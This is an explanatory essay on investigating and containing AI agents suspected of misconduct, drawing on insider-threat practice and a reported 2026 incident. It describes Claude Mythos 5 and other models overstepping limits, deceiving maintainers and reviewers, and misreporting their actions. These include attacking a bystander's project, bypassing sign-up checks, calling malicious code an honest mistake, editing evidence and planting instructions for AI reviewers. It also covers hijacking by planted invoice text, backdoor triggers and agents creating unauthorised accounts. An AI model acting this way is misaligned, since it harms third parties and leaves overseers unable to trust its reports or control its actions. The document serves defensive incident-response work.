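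A false alarm also does less harm to an agent than to a person. An employee under suspicion may lose a promotion or leave, and the National Research Council warned that polygraph screening could drive skilled people away from security work. Pausing an agent for ten minutes does it no harm, which is a good reason to set a lower threshold for agents than for people. The pause does delay the person waiting for the agent, however. OpenAI's new monitor stops a session and lets the user decide whether to continue. OpenAI made the first version deliberately cautious, then adjusted it to reduce unnecessary interruptions. If most interruptions are false alarms, users may learn to click "continue" without reading the warning.

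## Investigating a suspected agent

Many human cases begin when a person raises a concern, rather than with an alert from monitoring software. A colleague hears about a plan, a customer questions a charge, or an auditor finds two figures that don't match. In the earlier studies of sabotage and stolen defence material, somebody outside the plot knew about it in a quarter to a third of cases, but didn't necessarily report it. Some people stay silent because they feel loyal to the colleague, worry about being wrong, or don't know whom to tell, which is why many insider-risk programmes run confidential reporting lines.

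### Who might report an agent

An agent's users are the closest thing it has to colleagues. A clerk who works with the accounts agent may notice a supplier's new bank details and ask about them. But the clerk sees only the finished work, not the 60 tool calls behind it, and nobody watches a job that runs overnight. The supplier might well be the first to notice a problem with the €40,000 payment, when the money doesn't arrive.

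Outsiders noticed the misconduct in AISI's July 2026 incident, in which Claude Mythos 5 attacked a real software project during a cybersecurity test. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, a maintainer refused the malicious code, and a member of the public who was suspicious of the code opened it in an isolated environment. However, AISI credits the discovery to its own monitoring. The agent was using fake identities, so the outsiders could hardly have known whose it was. An organisation can put a contact address on everything its agents send, which would help if a hijacked agent kept using its normal account but not if it created new ones.

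Other agents seem to be unreliable informants. In the same incident, one agent left public messages offering to collaborate on the challenge and explaining how to reuse its accounts, which later agents found and used. The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face also left notes for one another. In both cases the agents were working on similar problems and could use the help. An agent with a different job and a different underlying model, such as one that reconciles payments at the end of the day, is more likely to catch a discrepancy. An organisation could give it a tool for reporting directly to the security team. The team would have to treat these reports as leads, since planted text could lead an agent to accuse a harmless one.

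### A human inquiry in order

Suppose a colleague reports that an engineer has been copying designs and is about to resign. In a careful inquiry, two or three people first check discreetly for an innocent explanation, such as a manager's request for a backup, and decide whether to restrict the engineer's access now or watch for longer. They keep the inquiry quiet to protect the engineer's reputation if the report is wrong, and to avoid giving the engineer a reason to delete anything if it is right.

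Next, the investigators preserve evidence. They copy the laptop's disk, the mailbox and the door records before anything overwrites them, compute a hash of each copy, and note everyone who handles it. They then use the copies to build a timeline, which often matters more than any single record. The engineer's copying of the designs may have been routine if it happened a week before a rival made an offer, but it looks much worse if it happened the day after.

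The investigators then consider motive and opportunity by asking who gained and who else could have used the account. A motive helps them decide where to look, but many people with a motive do nothing wrong.

Investigators usually interview the suspect late because their questions show the suspect what they already know. They start with open questions and only later raise the contradictions. They still need to check a confession, since people sometimes confess to things they didn't do. Finally, they write a finding that separates what they established from what they suspect. Dismissing somebody normally takes less proof than convicting them of a crime.

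Lawyers and personnel staff take part from the start. Lawyers advise on which records the company may open, whether a court could order it to hand over the inquiry's papers, and when it must tell the police, a regulator or customers. Personnel staff supply the employment history, make sure the engineer gets a fair hearing and the same treatment as anyone else, and protect the colleague who made the report from retaliation. They can also stop a manager with a grudge from running the inquiry.

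### Which protections fall away

An agent has no employment contract, private life or right to a hearing, so investigators can copy it, read its memory and question it 1,000 times without its consent. They have little need to protect its reputation, but some secrecy is still sensible because an obvious reaction would alert any attacker steering the agent.

Investigating an agent can also expose private information about people who are not under suspicion. An accounts agent's trace, for example, may contain salaries, home addresses and customers' complaints. AISI and Anthropic had this problem in the July incident because the transcripts named real developers. Järviniemi and colleagues describe an agreement that let a small number of researchers at each organisation analyse the full transcripts, while a larger group could see only redacted versions. Most companies could copy that arrangement.

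An inquiry into an agent can also become an inquiry into a person. If the trace shows that the clerk told the agent to change the bank details, the clerk becomes the suspect and all the usual protections apply. Personnel staff therefore still need to be available, though most cases may not require them. The model's provider takes over part of their role because it has the nearest thing to an employment history for the agent. Lawyers should check in advance that the contract requires the provider to keep old model versions and share relevant logs.

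| Step | Version for an agent |
|---|---|
| Triage | Hold any pending payment, suspend the session without closing it, and ask the user whether they requested the action |
| Preserving evidence | Copy the agent's whole situation, including everything it read |
| Timeline | Match the trace with each service's own log and find the first call that the task didn't need |
| Motive and opportunity | Work out which of the four causes applies, and who could write to anything the agent reads |
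| Interview | Question several copies, from several points in the record and in several wordings |
| Finding | Report how often the behaviour recurred under each condition, and which explanations are still open |

### Preserving the agent's situation

Investigators will want to put an agent back in exactly the same position, so they need more than a copy of the agent's log. A good log already records the model version, the standing instructions and what the agent read. Investigators also need the model's settings, the tool descriptions as they stood that day, the agent's memory from before and after the incident, and copies of any pages or files that the log identifies only by a hash. Web pages change and providers retire models, so a team that waits a month may be unable to reconstruct the case. Restarting the agent to see if it repeats the behavior is a bad first move, because a restart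 may wipe its working state and a new task may overwrite its memory.

A model can only take in a limited amount of text at once, so during long tasks the surrounding software periodically replaces the earlier part of the record with a summary, which the agent works from afterwards. This process is called compaction. In AISI's case, Järviniemi and colleagues found that the summary included words such as "persona" and "sim", which misleadingly described real people and systems as simulated. An investigator who kept only the latest summary might conclude that somebody had told the agent its target was fictional. Investigators need the text from both before and after each compaction to see where the idea came from.

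Evidence outside the organisation is easier to lose. When somebody publicly challenged Mythos 5's code, the agent edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless, so a page copied the next day would have shown only the edited version. AISI later worked with GitHub to remove what the agent had left behind. Removing such material protects the public, but investigators should copy it first.

The team also has to decide how far to search. Anthropic disclosed three other incidents in July 2026 after scanning roughly 141,000 transcripts of cyber tests in which its models might have had internet access. The scan missed a batch of transcripts, which staff found in August while gathering material for an outside reviewer. That batch contained a fourth incident, from January. Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. AISI had scanned about 40,000 old evaluation transcripts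 by the time iTnews published *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*. An employer could not search an employee's past conversations in this way.

### Four questions about the cause

Once the evidence is safe, investigators can try to work out whether the cause was stolen credentials, hijacking, a backdoor or misalignment. Much of this depends on replay: running the agent again from a recorded situation, either unchanged or with one detail altered. For the accounts agent's €40,000 payment, investigators can ask four questions, starting with the one that takes the least effort to answer.

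1. Did somebody else use the credential? A mismatch between the payment system's log and the agent's trace, or a request from an unfamiliar machine, points to a thief. That still leaves the question of how the key leaked, and the thief may have hijacked the agent to get it.
2. Did planted text come before the change? The investigators work backwards from the harmful call through everything the agent had read. A planted line may have sat in the agent's memory for weeks.
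3. Does the behaviour recur without that text? They replay the session from just before the agent read it, many times with the text and many times without.
4. Does it recur in another model? They put a model from a different developer in the same position.

Rewording the text is a better way than removing it to tell a hijack from a backdoor whose trigger was in the same document, because removal would stop both. A hijacked agent follows the meaning of the instruction, so a paraphrase should still work, while a backdoor that responds to an exact phrase should stay inactive. The invented figures below show how many of 20 replays might end in a fraudulent change under each cause.

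| Cause | Original invoice | Suspicious line removed | Same line reworded | Different model, original invoice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stolen credentials | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Hijacked | 18 | 0 | 17 | 11 |
| Backdoored, with the trigger in the invoice | 20 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Misaligned | 9 | 8 | 9 | 4 |

Real results will be harder to interpret. A second model may resist text that fooled the first, so a zero in the last column doesn't rule out a hijack. If a backdoor's trigger is a date, every replay that keeps the original date will produce the bad behaviour whatever the invoice contains, and the model will look misaligned. Investigators should also change details that shouldn't matter, such as the date or the supplier's name. Behaviour that vanishes when the date changes suggests a backdoor, while behaviour that becomes more common as a deadline approaches suggests misalignment.

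If several unrelated models do the same thing with no planted text, the organisation should also reread its own instructions, because the agents may be following them.

### What Mythos 5 did in July 2026

The AISI incident is the best-documented case of investigators trying to answer such questions. According to Anthropic, the task was a "capture the flag" challenge, in which the model had to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. The misconduct began on 25 July. On the morning of 28 July, AISI's security monitoring flagged data leaving a test system through Tor, a network that disguises where internet traffic comes from. The team began reviewing the agent's activity within minutes and soon found the malicious code it had submitted. The team stopped every run and isolated the machines within an hour of the alert.

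The response was fast, but the alert came three days late. AISI admits that the monitoring was general-purpose and that the evaluation was not monitored in real time. The review of all 122 runs, across seven models, found 19 actions outside the permitted scope in ten runs. Mythos 5 took 17 of those actions, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two.

In the worst run, according to XenoSpectrum's account of the October reports, Mythos 5 first tried permitted methods and failed. It concluded that the target system obtained software from GitHub, the code-hosting site, then looked for related projects and chose one whose developer had nothing to do with the test. It bypassed GitHub's sign-up checks, submitted malicious code and emailed the developer to urge approval. After an outside developer warned that the code was malicious, the model called the problem an honest mistake and pretended to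 fix it while trying to add the code again. It stopped only when it reached its text limit.

In six of the eight other Mythos 5 runs that Anthropic examined, the model repeatedly guessed the password of the evaluation computer, and in five it tried to plant instructions for AI systems that might review its code.

The first of the four questions is easy to answer here. The actions were in the agent's own transcripts, so nobody else was using its credentials. The second is a little harder. AISI does not report that any outsider planted instructions, but some of its own prompts were faulty and prohibited access to part of the network that the intended solution required. Mythos 5 attempted to attack the prohibited route in seven of the ten runs with such a prompt. The faulty prompts probably contributed to the unsanctioned actions, but AISI also saw such actions in runs where the agent had everything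 it needed to solve the challenge properly.

The messages that one agent left for others make the case harder to interpret, because an agent that follows them is acting on text from an unfamiliar source, much as a hijacked agent does. To find out how much the messages affected the later runs, an investigator would have to replay those runs without them.

### What the replays changed

Järviniemi and colleagues went back to the moment when Mythos 5 was about to submit the malicious code. They had the software compact the record, replaced misleading words such as "persona" with neutral ones, and then edited the summary. They prepared 16 edits, each suggesting or stating that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the test, or that the model was on the real internet. They ran 25 replays with no edits, 25 with two, 25 with four and so on up to 16, choosing the edits at random. In each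 replay the model had up to 50 turns to continue. A simulator with no internet access made up the replies to the model's tool calls, so nobody was at risk.

They also asked the model directly, from the same starting points, whether the attack would harm a real person and whether it was in scope. So for each version of the facts, they had a result for what the model did and another for what it said when asked.

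Mythos 5's answers changed as the evidence increased, and with about four edits it said more often than not that the attack was harmful and out of scope. Its behaviour did not change, however, and even with all 16 edits it continued the attack in every replay. Continuing the attack includes preparing a harmful action as well as carrying one out.

The model's behavior did change when the researchers added a much blunter section to the summary, headed "DO NOT ATTACK". It went ahead with the attack in three of 25 replays, down from all 25. Järviniemi and colleagues are right to find the remaining three concerning, but the drop shows that the summary was influencing the model. The model mostly obeyed an explicit prohibition but did not infer the same prohibition from the fact that its target was a bystander.

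Anthropic's earlier work on a different incident, in which Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public library that supplies most Python software, helps explain this. Researchers replayed the run and added a reminder about which systems were in scope. When the reminder was the last thing the model had read, it stopped at once in 90% of replays. When it had taken three more turns after the reminder, it stopped in only 40%. Anthropic calls this a momentum effect. The AISI replays began after the model had done most of the work for its attack, which may be one reason why facts alone had so little influence.

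AISI then tested whether other models would do the same. Six of the seven models in the main comparison often attacked in situations where they said, when asked, that attacking would harm real people. The seventh, Claude Opus 5.5, did not attack. AISI also built 100 new simulated scenarios in which a model has a cybersecurity challenge to work on and a tempting outside target. The table shows the share of runs in which each model tried to deliver malicious code to that target and, for runs in which it held back, the main reason found in its reasoning.

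| Model | Tried to deliver malicious code | Main reason for not doing so |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Harmful or out of scope |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Harmful or out of scope |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1% | Harmful or out of scope |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Harmful or out of scope |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0% | Harmful or out of scope |
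| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical obstacles |

Two models, GPT-5.5 and Opus 5.5, have a rate of zero, but GPT-5.5's is less reassuring. A model that holds back because it can't get past a sign-up form may go ahead once the form is easier or the model is more capable. Opus 4.8's rate may also be too low, since it ran out of room for text in 153 of its 200 runs.

A backdoor in Mythos 5 is an unlikely explanation for this pattern, because models from two developers behaved similarly and no one has found a trigger they share. The pattern fits a kind of misalignment in which the agent has no goal beyond finishing its task but will harm third parties to do so.

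### What an agent's confession is worth

If an employee admits in an interview that they knew an act would hurt someone, the admission is strong evidence of intent. Mythos 5 repeatedly made the same sort of admission, but this is weaker evidence because the copy that answered had just been asked to think about harm, unlike the copy that carried on with the attack. The admission shows that the model can make the judgement, but not whether it did so while attacking.

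A suspected agent's written reasoning gives investigators some help. Järviniemi and colleagues found that models mentioned harm to real people or systems at any point in only 11% to 57% of the runs where they attacked, depending on the model. Attacking without considering harm, at least in writing, resembles recklessness more than malice, and it suggests different remedies. Giving such an agent more information about the victim may achieve nothing. Making it stop and answer a question about harm before each risky step might work better, provided its answer determines what happens next.

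The wording of a question also affects what an investigator finds. When the researchers asked whether the maintainer was real, they found a clear gap between answers and behaviour in only three models, Mythos 5, Opus 4.8 and Opus 5. Asking whether a real person would suffer harm revealed the gap in several more models, where an investigator who asked only the first question would have missed it.

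Denials were no more reliable. When Mythos 5 said that the maintainer was simulated, it often supported this with bad arguments. In 90% of its responses, it cited a file in the maintainer's project called CLAUDE.md, which holds instructions for an AI coding assistant, as a sign that the maintainer was a bot or bait, though plenty of human programmers have such a file. The researchers compiled 15 kinds of invalid argument, and every one they observed supported the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated, which allowed the attack to continue. Random mistakes would sometimes have supported the opposite conclusion. The researchers call this motivated reasoning and think the motive was probably to complete the task, though they concede that this is hard to establish.

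Anthropic tested its interview technique more directly on the PyPI incident. Mythos 5 acknowledged possible harm in 13% of its answers under the ordinary wording and in 27% when told that its reply was a private note the operators would not read. The timing of the interview made a larger difference. Shortly after the model committed to uploading the package, it acknowledged a possible real-world impact in about 88% of answers. By its 250th action, out of nearly 1,900, this had fallen to about 15%.

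Pressing the model did not make it more candid. In some answers it had conceded a small chance of harm, such as 10%, and the researchers then asked why it was continuing. In 56% of these cases it withdrew the concession and claimed there was no risk. It stopped or scaled down what it was doing in only 7%. People under questioning also retreat to a safer story, but an investigator can usually learn something from the retreat. The model's retreat may show only that it defends whatever it is already doing when challenged.

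In July, Anthropic announced that its models seemed to have attacked real targets because they believed the targets were part of a simulation. Its main evidence was that the models repeatedly wrote this. In September, it withdrew the explanation and accepted that it should not have based such strong claims on the models' own statements. A second model in the same investigation admitted under questioning that its reasoning had been biased, so agents, like people, differ in how forthcoming they are.

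Investigators should keep interviewing agents, because interviews take little effort and sometimes suggest what to test next. They should begin with an open question such as "What is going on?", put it to many copies of the agent at several points in the record, and avoid hinting at the answer they expect. They can then check each answer with a replay. For example, if an agent says a particular invoice caused its behaviour, they can remove the invoice and see whether the behaviour stops.

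### Where replay can mislead

The simplest problem with replays is that the same model in the same position may act differently each time. A few clean replays, like a few clean tests before deployment, therefore don't show that an incident can't recur. Comparisons need even more runs. Suppose the agent misbehaves in five of ten replays with the suspicious text and two of ten without it. A gap at least that large would turn up about one time in six even if the text made no difference. If the counts were 50 of 100 and 20 of 100, chance would no longer be a plausible explanation.

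An agent can also look better than it is by chance. In another of Anthropic's incidents, an internal research model broke into outside systems, realised that they were real and stopped. Its restraint may have been luck rather than good judgement, because when the researchers resampled from similar points, the model carried on attacking in most of the samples.

A replay also changes the agent's surroundings, because a simulator has to supply the replies that the real systems gave, and it can get details wrong. GPT-6 Astra noticed the simulation and stated in 89% of the runs in AISI's 100 scenarios that its tool results were fabricated, so the researchers left it out of the main analysis of the incident. A company replaying its accounts agent has an easier job because it can restore a backup of its own database, but the agent may still notice that no new email has arrived since March.

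Starting a replay in the middle also has a drawback. Anthropic points out that the replay can inherit misbehaviour from earlier in the record, because a model tends to continue what it has been doing. Investigators then see how the model behaves when it is already halfway through an attack. To learn why it started, they need to replay from before the first bad decision, even though this takes longer and many of the runs will diverge from the original.

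Evaluation awareness is most troublesome when someone wants to know whether an update has fixed the fault. Mythos 5 considered that the scenario might be an alignment test in only 2% of runs. Newer Anthropic models did so much more often, and their attack rates were much lower. Järviniemi and colleagues can't tell how much of the improvement is real, and an organisation that replays an incident on a new version will have the same difficulty. If the new model repeats the offence, the fault is still there, but if it behaves well, that may only be because it recognised the test.

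### Looking inside the model

Investigators can examine a model's internal activity for evidence that doesn't depend on the model's account of itself. Anthropic used two methods to do this for its own incidents. One describes in ordinary language what a pattern of activity seems to represent. The other measures how closely the activity resembles the activity that usually precedes a given word. If a model writes that its target is simulated but both methods detect something like "real company", an investigator has reason to doubt the written statement.

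In the PyPI case, Anthropic claims only that these methods weakly suggested that Mythos 5's statements sometimes conflicted with its internal state or overstated its confidence. The first method can produce fabricated details, and the second produces only scores for single words. Researchers have more experience interpreting the model's written reasoning and its answers to questions, so Anthropic still trusts those more than the newer methods. That is an uncomfortable position, given how badly the answers performed.

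Part of the case against Mythos 5 came from a simpler comparison that needs no access to its internals. Researchers showed fresh copies of the model each tool result from the PyPI incident by itself and asked whether it came from a real or a simulated system. The copies judged 79% of the results to be signs of a real system. During the incident, the model had clearly labelled incoming evidence as real in about 1% of its actions. The model could evidently recognise the signs, but something about being in the middle of the task prevented it. A customer could run this test on a rented model with a few thousand questions.

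Providers can also search their training records, which AISI did not have. Järviniemi and colleagues suspect that training rewarded Mythos 5 for reaching whatever conclusion let it finish the task, but they call their evidence relatively indirect. Anthropic searched its training data for the cause of the biased reasoning in its incidents and found no single root cause.

Employers face a milder form of this problem when a department investigates its own star performer, and they usually bring in somebody from outside. AISI and Anthropic have both brought in METR, an independent evaluator. AISI is sharing the July transcripts, and Anthropic has given METR access to transcripts of its own incidents and permission to talk to its staff. A company investigating its accounts agent is unlikely to get that much help. It will often be able to conclude only that the agent made the change, that no planted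 text or stolen key explains it, and that the behaviour recurs in a certain share of replays for unknown reasons.

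## Containing the agent and learning from the case

An organisation often has to stop a suspected insider before it knows exactly what happened, and with people a clumsy response can lead to further harm. Shaw and Sellers describe a chief information officer who was fired for using his position to monitor executives' communications. Several years later he hacked the company. After he was caught, he said his motive was the humiliation of being treated abruptly, rudely and angrily by security staff. He had an obvious reason to blame somebody else, but the company could easily have treated him more politely.

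### Dismissal as a trigger

Shaw and Sellers also say that dismissed employees carried out more than 80% of sabotage incidents in a study of critical infrastructure. That figure is probably wrong. Their endnote doesn't make clear which study they mean, but the most likely candidate is the U.S. Secret Service and CERT study of 49 sabotage cases, which they cite elsewhere. In that study, 59% of the saboteurs were former employees or contractors, and 48% of those had been fired. Fired staff made up about 28% of all the saboteurs, or about a third including layoffs.

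Dismissal was the most common triggering event, at 47%. But 38% of the former staff had resigned, so an organisation that takes precautions only with people it fires would miss many saboteurs.

Some insiders also still had access after losing their jobs. In 26% of the cases, the employer had never disabled the insider's access. In another 31%, the employer had disabled it but the insider got in anyway, sometimes through a route the employer had left open. One company disabled a system administrator's account immediately but forgot to remove his remote access through the firewall and change the main administrator password. He put the system out of action for three days. In 65% of the 26 cases with information about shared passwords, the organisation had not changed them when somebody left.

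### The order of removal

Gardner and colleagues recommend a termination checklist that states who does each task, who verifies it and when it is due. The IT department closes all of the departing employee's accounts, including those for cloud services, backups and the company's social media. If the employee had special privileges, it also changes the passwords for shared accounts, network devices and test systems. Other departments collect badges, keys, laptops and the devices that generate login codes.

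The checklist doesn't set a strict order, but the Interagency Security Committee's *Managing Risk of Adverse/Involuntary Employee Separations* (2024) ties the timing to risk. The committee guides security at civilian US government sites. Its document rates retirement as low risk, layoffs as moderate and dismissal for misconduct as high.

Before a high-risk dismissal, managers, lawyers and security staff agree a plan and tell the IT department when the meeting will be. The organisation ends the person's access to systems and buildings at about the time of the meeting, or earlier if the person could do damage remotely. At least two people explain the decision in private, without arguing or assigning blame. The organisation then recovers its equipment and tells colleagues that the person has left, so nobody lets them back in.

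Gardner and colleagues add a review of the person's activity for at least 30 days before and after departure, or 90 days if the data exist. The later period matters because a former employee may still do damage, as in one of their cases, where a former IT director used his old password about a month after his dismissal to delete roughly 1,000 files.

### What a pause leaves running

An organisation can pause an agent in the middle of a task without holding a meeting or giving a reason, but other work may depend on the agent. If the accounts agent also answers suppliers' questions and prepares figures for the month-end report, pausing it stops both jobs too. Removing only its ability to make payments or change records may be enough, at least until somebody has looked at the case.

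Closing the agent's account can also leave a lot running.

| What may continue | Why | What stops it |
|---|---|---|
| Other copies of the agent | They may use different keys | Suspend every copy with the same fault |
| Delegated tasks | Another agent is doing them under its own account | Trace and cancel tasks the first agent created |
| Scheduled jobs | The scheduler often has a separate account | Freeze the queue |
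| Open sessions | Some access tokens work until they expire | End the sessions as well as revoking the key |
| Stored memory | The next session will load it | Isolate the memory and check it |
| Other credentials | The agent may have copied keys or created accounts | Change every secret it could read and delete the new accounts |

Human insiders exploit the same gaps. In 20% of the sabotage cases, the insider used an unauthorised account they had created, as OpenAI's agents later did.

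### One hijacked agent

*SoK* (2026), a survey of ways to attack agents, recommends containing an agent by revoking credentials, blocking outgoing traffic, freezing queues and saving a copy of the agent's working environment, logs and memory. For the accounts agent that changed a supplier's bank details after reading a planted invoice, the full response might run as follows.

1. Hold every payment the agent has scheduled, and ask the bank to recall the €40,000.
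2. Suspend the session without closing it, and copy its state, memory and logs.
3. Revoke the agent's credentials, end its open sessions and block its outgoing connections.
4. Freeze its queued, scheduled and delegated tasks.
5. Isolate the invoice and find every other agent that has read it.
6. Trace the false bank details to every place they reached, and correct each copy.
7. Replay the invoice to check that the fix works, then restart the agent with new credentials and narrower permissions.

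The first four steps should take minutes, so the staff on duty need the authority and the scripts to carry them out without calling a meeting. *SoK* also recommends rehearsing such incidents and turning each real one into a test that later versions of the agent must pass.

Step 6 will probably take longest. Suppose the agent wrote the new bank details into its memory, a nightly summary repeated them, and a second agent copied them from the summary into a supplier directory. Deleting the invoice would leave three false copies, and any of them could redirect next month's payment. *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (2026) argues that a rollback has to cover these descendants as well as the object first reported. It also points out that investigators can measure a rollback's completeness only over the descendants they have found. Even after correcting all four records, they may have missed others,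 so the organisation should keep watching for the false account number long after the agent is back at work.

### A flaw shared by 500 agents

If the fault lies in a model that 500 agents use, working through that list 500 times would be too slow. Suppose 40 of the agents can move money, 110 can change records or send messages outside the organisation, and 350 can only read and summarise internal documents. The team should first remove the dangerous permissions from the first two groups, preferably with one change at a point that all their requests pass through. The other 350 can do less damage directly, but people and other agents may act on what they write, so the team should add a warning to their output until it has checked the model.

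*Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) sets out a response to a hidden trigger that subverts many agents at once. The response starts by revoking the credentials of agents and automated services, blocking outgoing traffic, stopping automatic forwarding and making shared storage read-only. These steps work even before anyone knows what the trigger is or where the fault lies. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) applies a similar principle to much larger emergencies. It recommends that responders target the infrastructure an AI system needs, and accepts that the system may survive in a contained state. Containment is sensible for a company too, because deleting 500 agents would destroy evidence and achieve little more than cutting them off.

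Replacing the model comes later and may not end the incident. *Compositional Threat Analysis* warns that the fault may be in startup instructions, plugins, stored memories or document indexes, which a new model would inherit. It recommends rebuilding each of these from a protected, known-good source, and reconstructing memories from records of clear origin. At least one backup should be offline or under separate administration, where ordinary agents can't reach it.

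Choosing a replacement model is hard because the previous version may share the flaw, while a different developer's model may handle the organisation's instructions badly. It makes sense to keep a tested alternative for the few services that can't stop, and to let people do some of the other work for a day or two. The team can later restart five agents, then 50, then the rest. If the organisation rents the model, it should alert the provider at once, since other customers may have the same problem.

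### How much time there is

Human cases often unfold over weeks. One former consultant in the sabotage study kept getting into a client's network, and investigators took several weeks to identify him. A systems administrator in Gardner and colleagues' files waited six months after resigning to email 5,600 of his former employer's customers about a security flaw. These individual cases don't establish an average response time.

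*Most companies count AI agents as insiders* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports much shorter times from a survey by Trellix, which sells security products. The 600 security chiefs surveyed said an insider incident took about seven hours to detect and another eight to respond to. Careless or accidental actions by staff and other trusted users made up 43% of the incidents on average, and these may be easier to find than deliberate sabotage. The times are also the respondents' own estimates, and they exclude incidents that nobody noticed.

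Even 15 hours is too long for an agent. At the average pace of the Hugging Face intrusion, about 2.7 actions a minute, agents would take more than 2,400 actions in that time. The accounts agent needs only one action to change the bank details. Hiring faster analysts won't solve this, because the harm may be complete before anyone opens the alert.

One option is to build the response into the software that runs the agent. *AIR* (2026) describes a framework that puts checks, containment and recovery into the agent's working cycle, along with measures to prevent a repeat. A response can then start between tool calls. But a subverted agent may not carry out a response against itself, so the decision to block a call should rest with software the agent can't change.

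### When to suspend automatically

Automatic suspension is worthwhile when the loss it prevents is greater than the cost of interrupting harmless work. Suppose an organisation runs 1,000 sessions a day, one of them harmful, and a detector has a recall of 80% and a false-positive rate of 1%. On an average day, automatic suspension would stop 0.8 harmful sessions and about 10 harmless ones. If each harmful session would cause a €40,000 loss, suspension prevents 0.8 × €40,000 = €32,000 in losses a day.

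If each false alarm delays a clerk by half an hour and costs €30, false alarms cost €300 a day, and automatic suspension is easily justified even though more than nine in ten alerts are false. If each false alarm stops an order system and loses €5,000, the total is €50,000 a day, and automatic suspension does more harm than good. The break-even point is €3,200 per false alarm.

The saving should include only losses that a person would have been too late to prevent. If the bank could usually recover half the money, the saving would fall to €16,000 a day and the break-even point to €1,600. When an agent copies documents slowly over several weeks, an analyst has time to investigate first, so stopping it automatically gains little. Payments, mass deletions and messages to outsiders are better candidates for automatic stopping because they are quick and hard to undo.

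Holding one action is usually cheaper than stopping a whole session, and stopping a session is far cheaper than stopping every copy. If each of the 10 daily false alarms paused all 500 agents at €30 per agent, the cost would be €150,000 a day. A general shutdown should therefore need stronger evidence, such as a sudden rise in alerts across many agents or a confirmed fault in the model. Otherwise, an attacker could plant suspicious text to make the organisation switch off its own services.

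Somebody also has to be available to release a suspended agent. If nobody works at weekends, a half-hour delay can become two days, which makes suspension harder to justify.

### Deterrence and support

Organisations also try to prevent the next case by making people less willing to cause harm. Punishment is the traditional method, but 85% of the insiders in the sabotage study had not considered how severe the consequences might be. The study can't show how many other people the threat of punishment deterred.

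Gardner and colleagues think more attention should go to support, by which they mean employees' belief that their employer values them and treats them fairly. They rated three cases of deliberate harm by disgruntled insiders and found poor support in all three, although two of the insiders got on fairly well with their colleagues. In a survey with 23 responses, organisations with higher ratings for support reported less misbehaviour. Both samples are tiny, and misbehaviour could have led managers in the surveyed organisations to treat staff more harshly, but fair treatment is worth having anyway.

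Neither the threat of punishment nor kind treatment clearly applies to an agent. An agent has no salary, career or liberty to lose, and threatening to replace it could backfire, as it did in Anthropic's *Agentic Misalignment* experiments. Kind treatment doesn't protect against a planted invoice or a stolen key.

Compliance bulletins and channels for raising concerns, two measures from insider-risk programmes, may be an exception. *Can we steer AI models toward safer actions* describes tests of both in the same blackmail scenario. An agent might use such a channel without feeling loyal or afraid, because it offers another way to deal with the problem. If so, the measures work by changing the agent's instructions and options. An organisation would need to test them on its own agents, because one simple scenario is a narrow basis for a policy.

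Removing an agent's permissions is more dependable than correcting its instructions because it works whatever the cause. An agent with no payment tool can't make a payment itself, whether it is hijacked, backdoored or misaligned. Correcting instructions also helps, but Mythos 5 sometimes attacked in replays despite an explicit order not to.

### From cases to shared knowledge

The CERT repository recorded human cases in a consistent form so that they could be compared. Researchers gathered information about the organisation, the perpetrator and the incident (Costa, 2014). MITRE also receives raw case data from government and industry, and the Center for Threat-Informed Defense's *Insider Threat TTP Knowledge Base* lists techniques that insiders have used on IT systems.

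Organisations that keep their own records may still describe the same event in incompatible ways. Carnegie Mellon University's *Insider Incident Data Exchange Standard* (2024) provides a common structure for case data, with examples and software for using it. *Getting the Most Out of Your Insider Risk Data with IIDES*, from the university's Software Engineering Institute, presented the standard to practitioners in March 2025. GovEvents' *New Data Exchange Standard Eases Insider Incident Data Collection* says the design lets practitioners remove identifying details before sharing a case. A shared format makes cases easier to exchange, but a company that fears embarrassment or a lawsuit may still keep its cases to itself.

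An agent record could keep the same three headings, but the entries would have to change.

| Heading | Human record | Agent record |
|---|---|---|
| Organisation | Employer and industry | The organisation running the agent, the model's developer and the suppliers of its tools |
| Perpetrator | Job, background and motive | Model version, instructions, permissions, memory and number of copies |
| Incident | Method, date and damage | The trace, what the agent had read, replay results, and the times of the first harmful action, the alert and containment |

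A workable test for including a case, in place of a conviction, is that logs show an agent caused harm using access it was given, even if nobody has established why. The record should also include near misses and the number of harmless sessions in the same period. The harmless sessions would provide the comparison group that the CERT repository lacks.

*Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) sorts the causes of incidents into the system's design, the circumstances it was working in, and errors in how it handled information or chose and carried out actions. It proposes that an incident report give the exact model and system version, the settings, the tools and a redacted log. The developer would keep the complete log, the record of changes to the model and the state of each tool, and give them to investigators on request.

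Ezell and colleagues illustrate the need with EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot that researchers reported and Microsoft fixed. Hidden instructions in an email could make the assistant reveal confidential data. Public notices described what happened, but Ezell and colleagues could not tell from them whether the model had mistaken the instructions for the user's or had recognised that they came from someone else and followed them anyway. Those two failures might need different fixes.

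Existing AI incident databases rely mostly on news stories and voluntary submissions, so they rarely contain this kind of evidence. Pogorelec's article mentions an agent that got into non-public files on an Australian government Medicare portal in June 2026 while researching public spending on medicines. A database could count that incident from the news report, but another organisation would need to see the agent's permissions and trace to check whether its own agents might do the same.

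Keeping full logs can conflict with privacy, and some customers have agreements under which the developer stores nothing. Ezell and colleagues suggest a standard retention period, with longer storage for riskier work such as financial decisions. They concede that a full investigation may be impossible if nobody kept the data.

### Proposals for sharing AI incidents

Gekker and colleagues asked more than 20 leaders and experts to rank priorities for AI security. Sharing information about incidents ranked second for importance and sixth for cost-effectiveness, and common incident response plans ranked third for cost-effectiveness. The researchers propose trusted channels between AI companies, other industries and government. The ranking reflects the priorities of a small group of specialists, and there is not yet evidence that such channels reduce harm.

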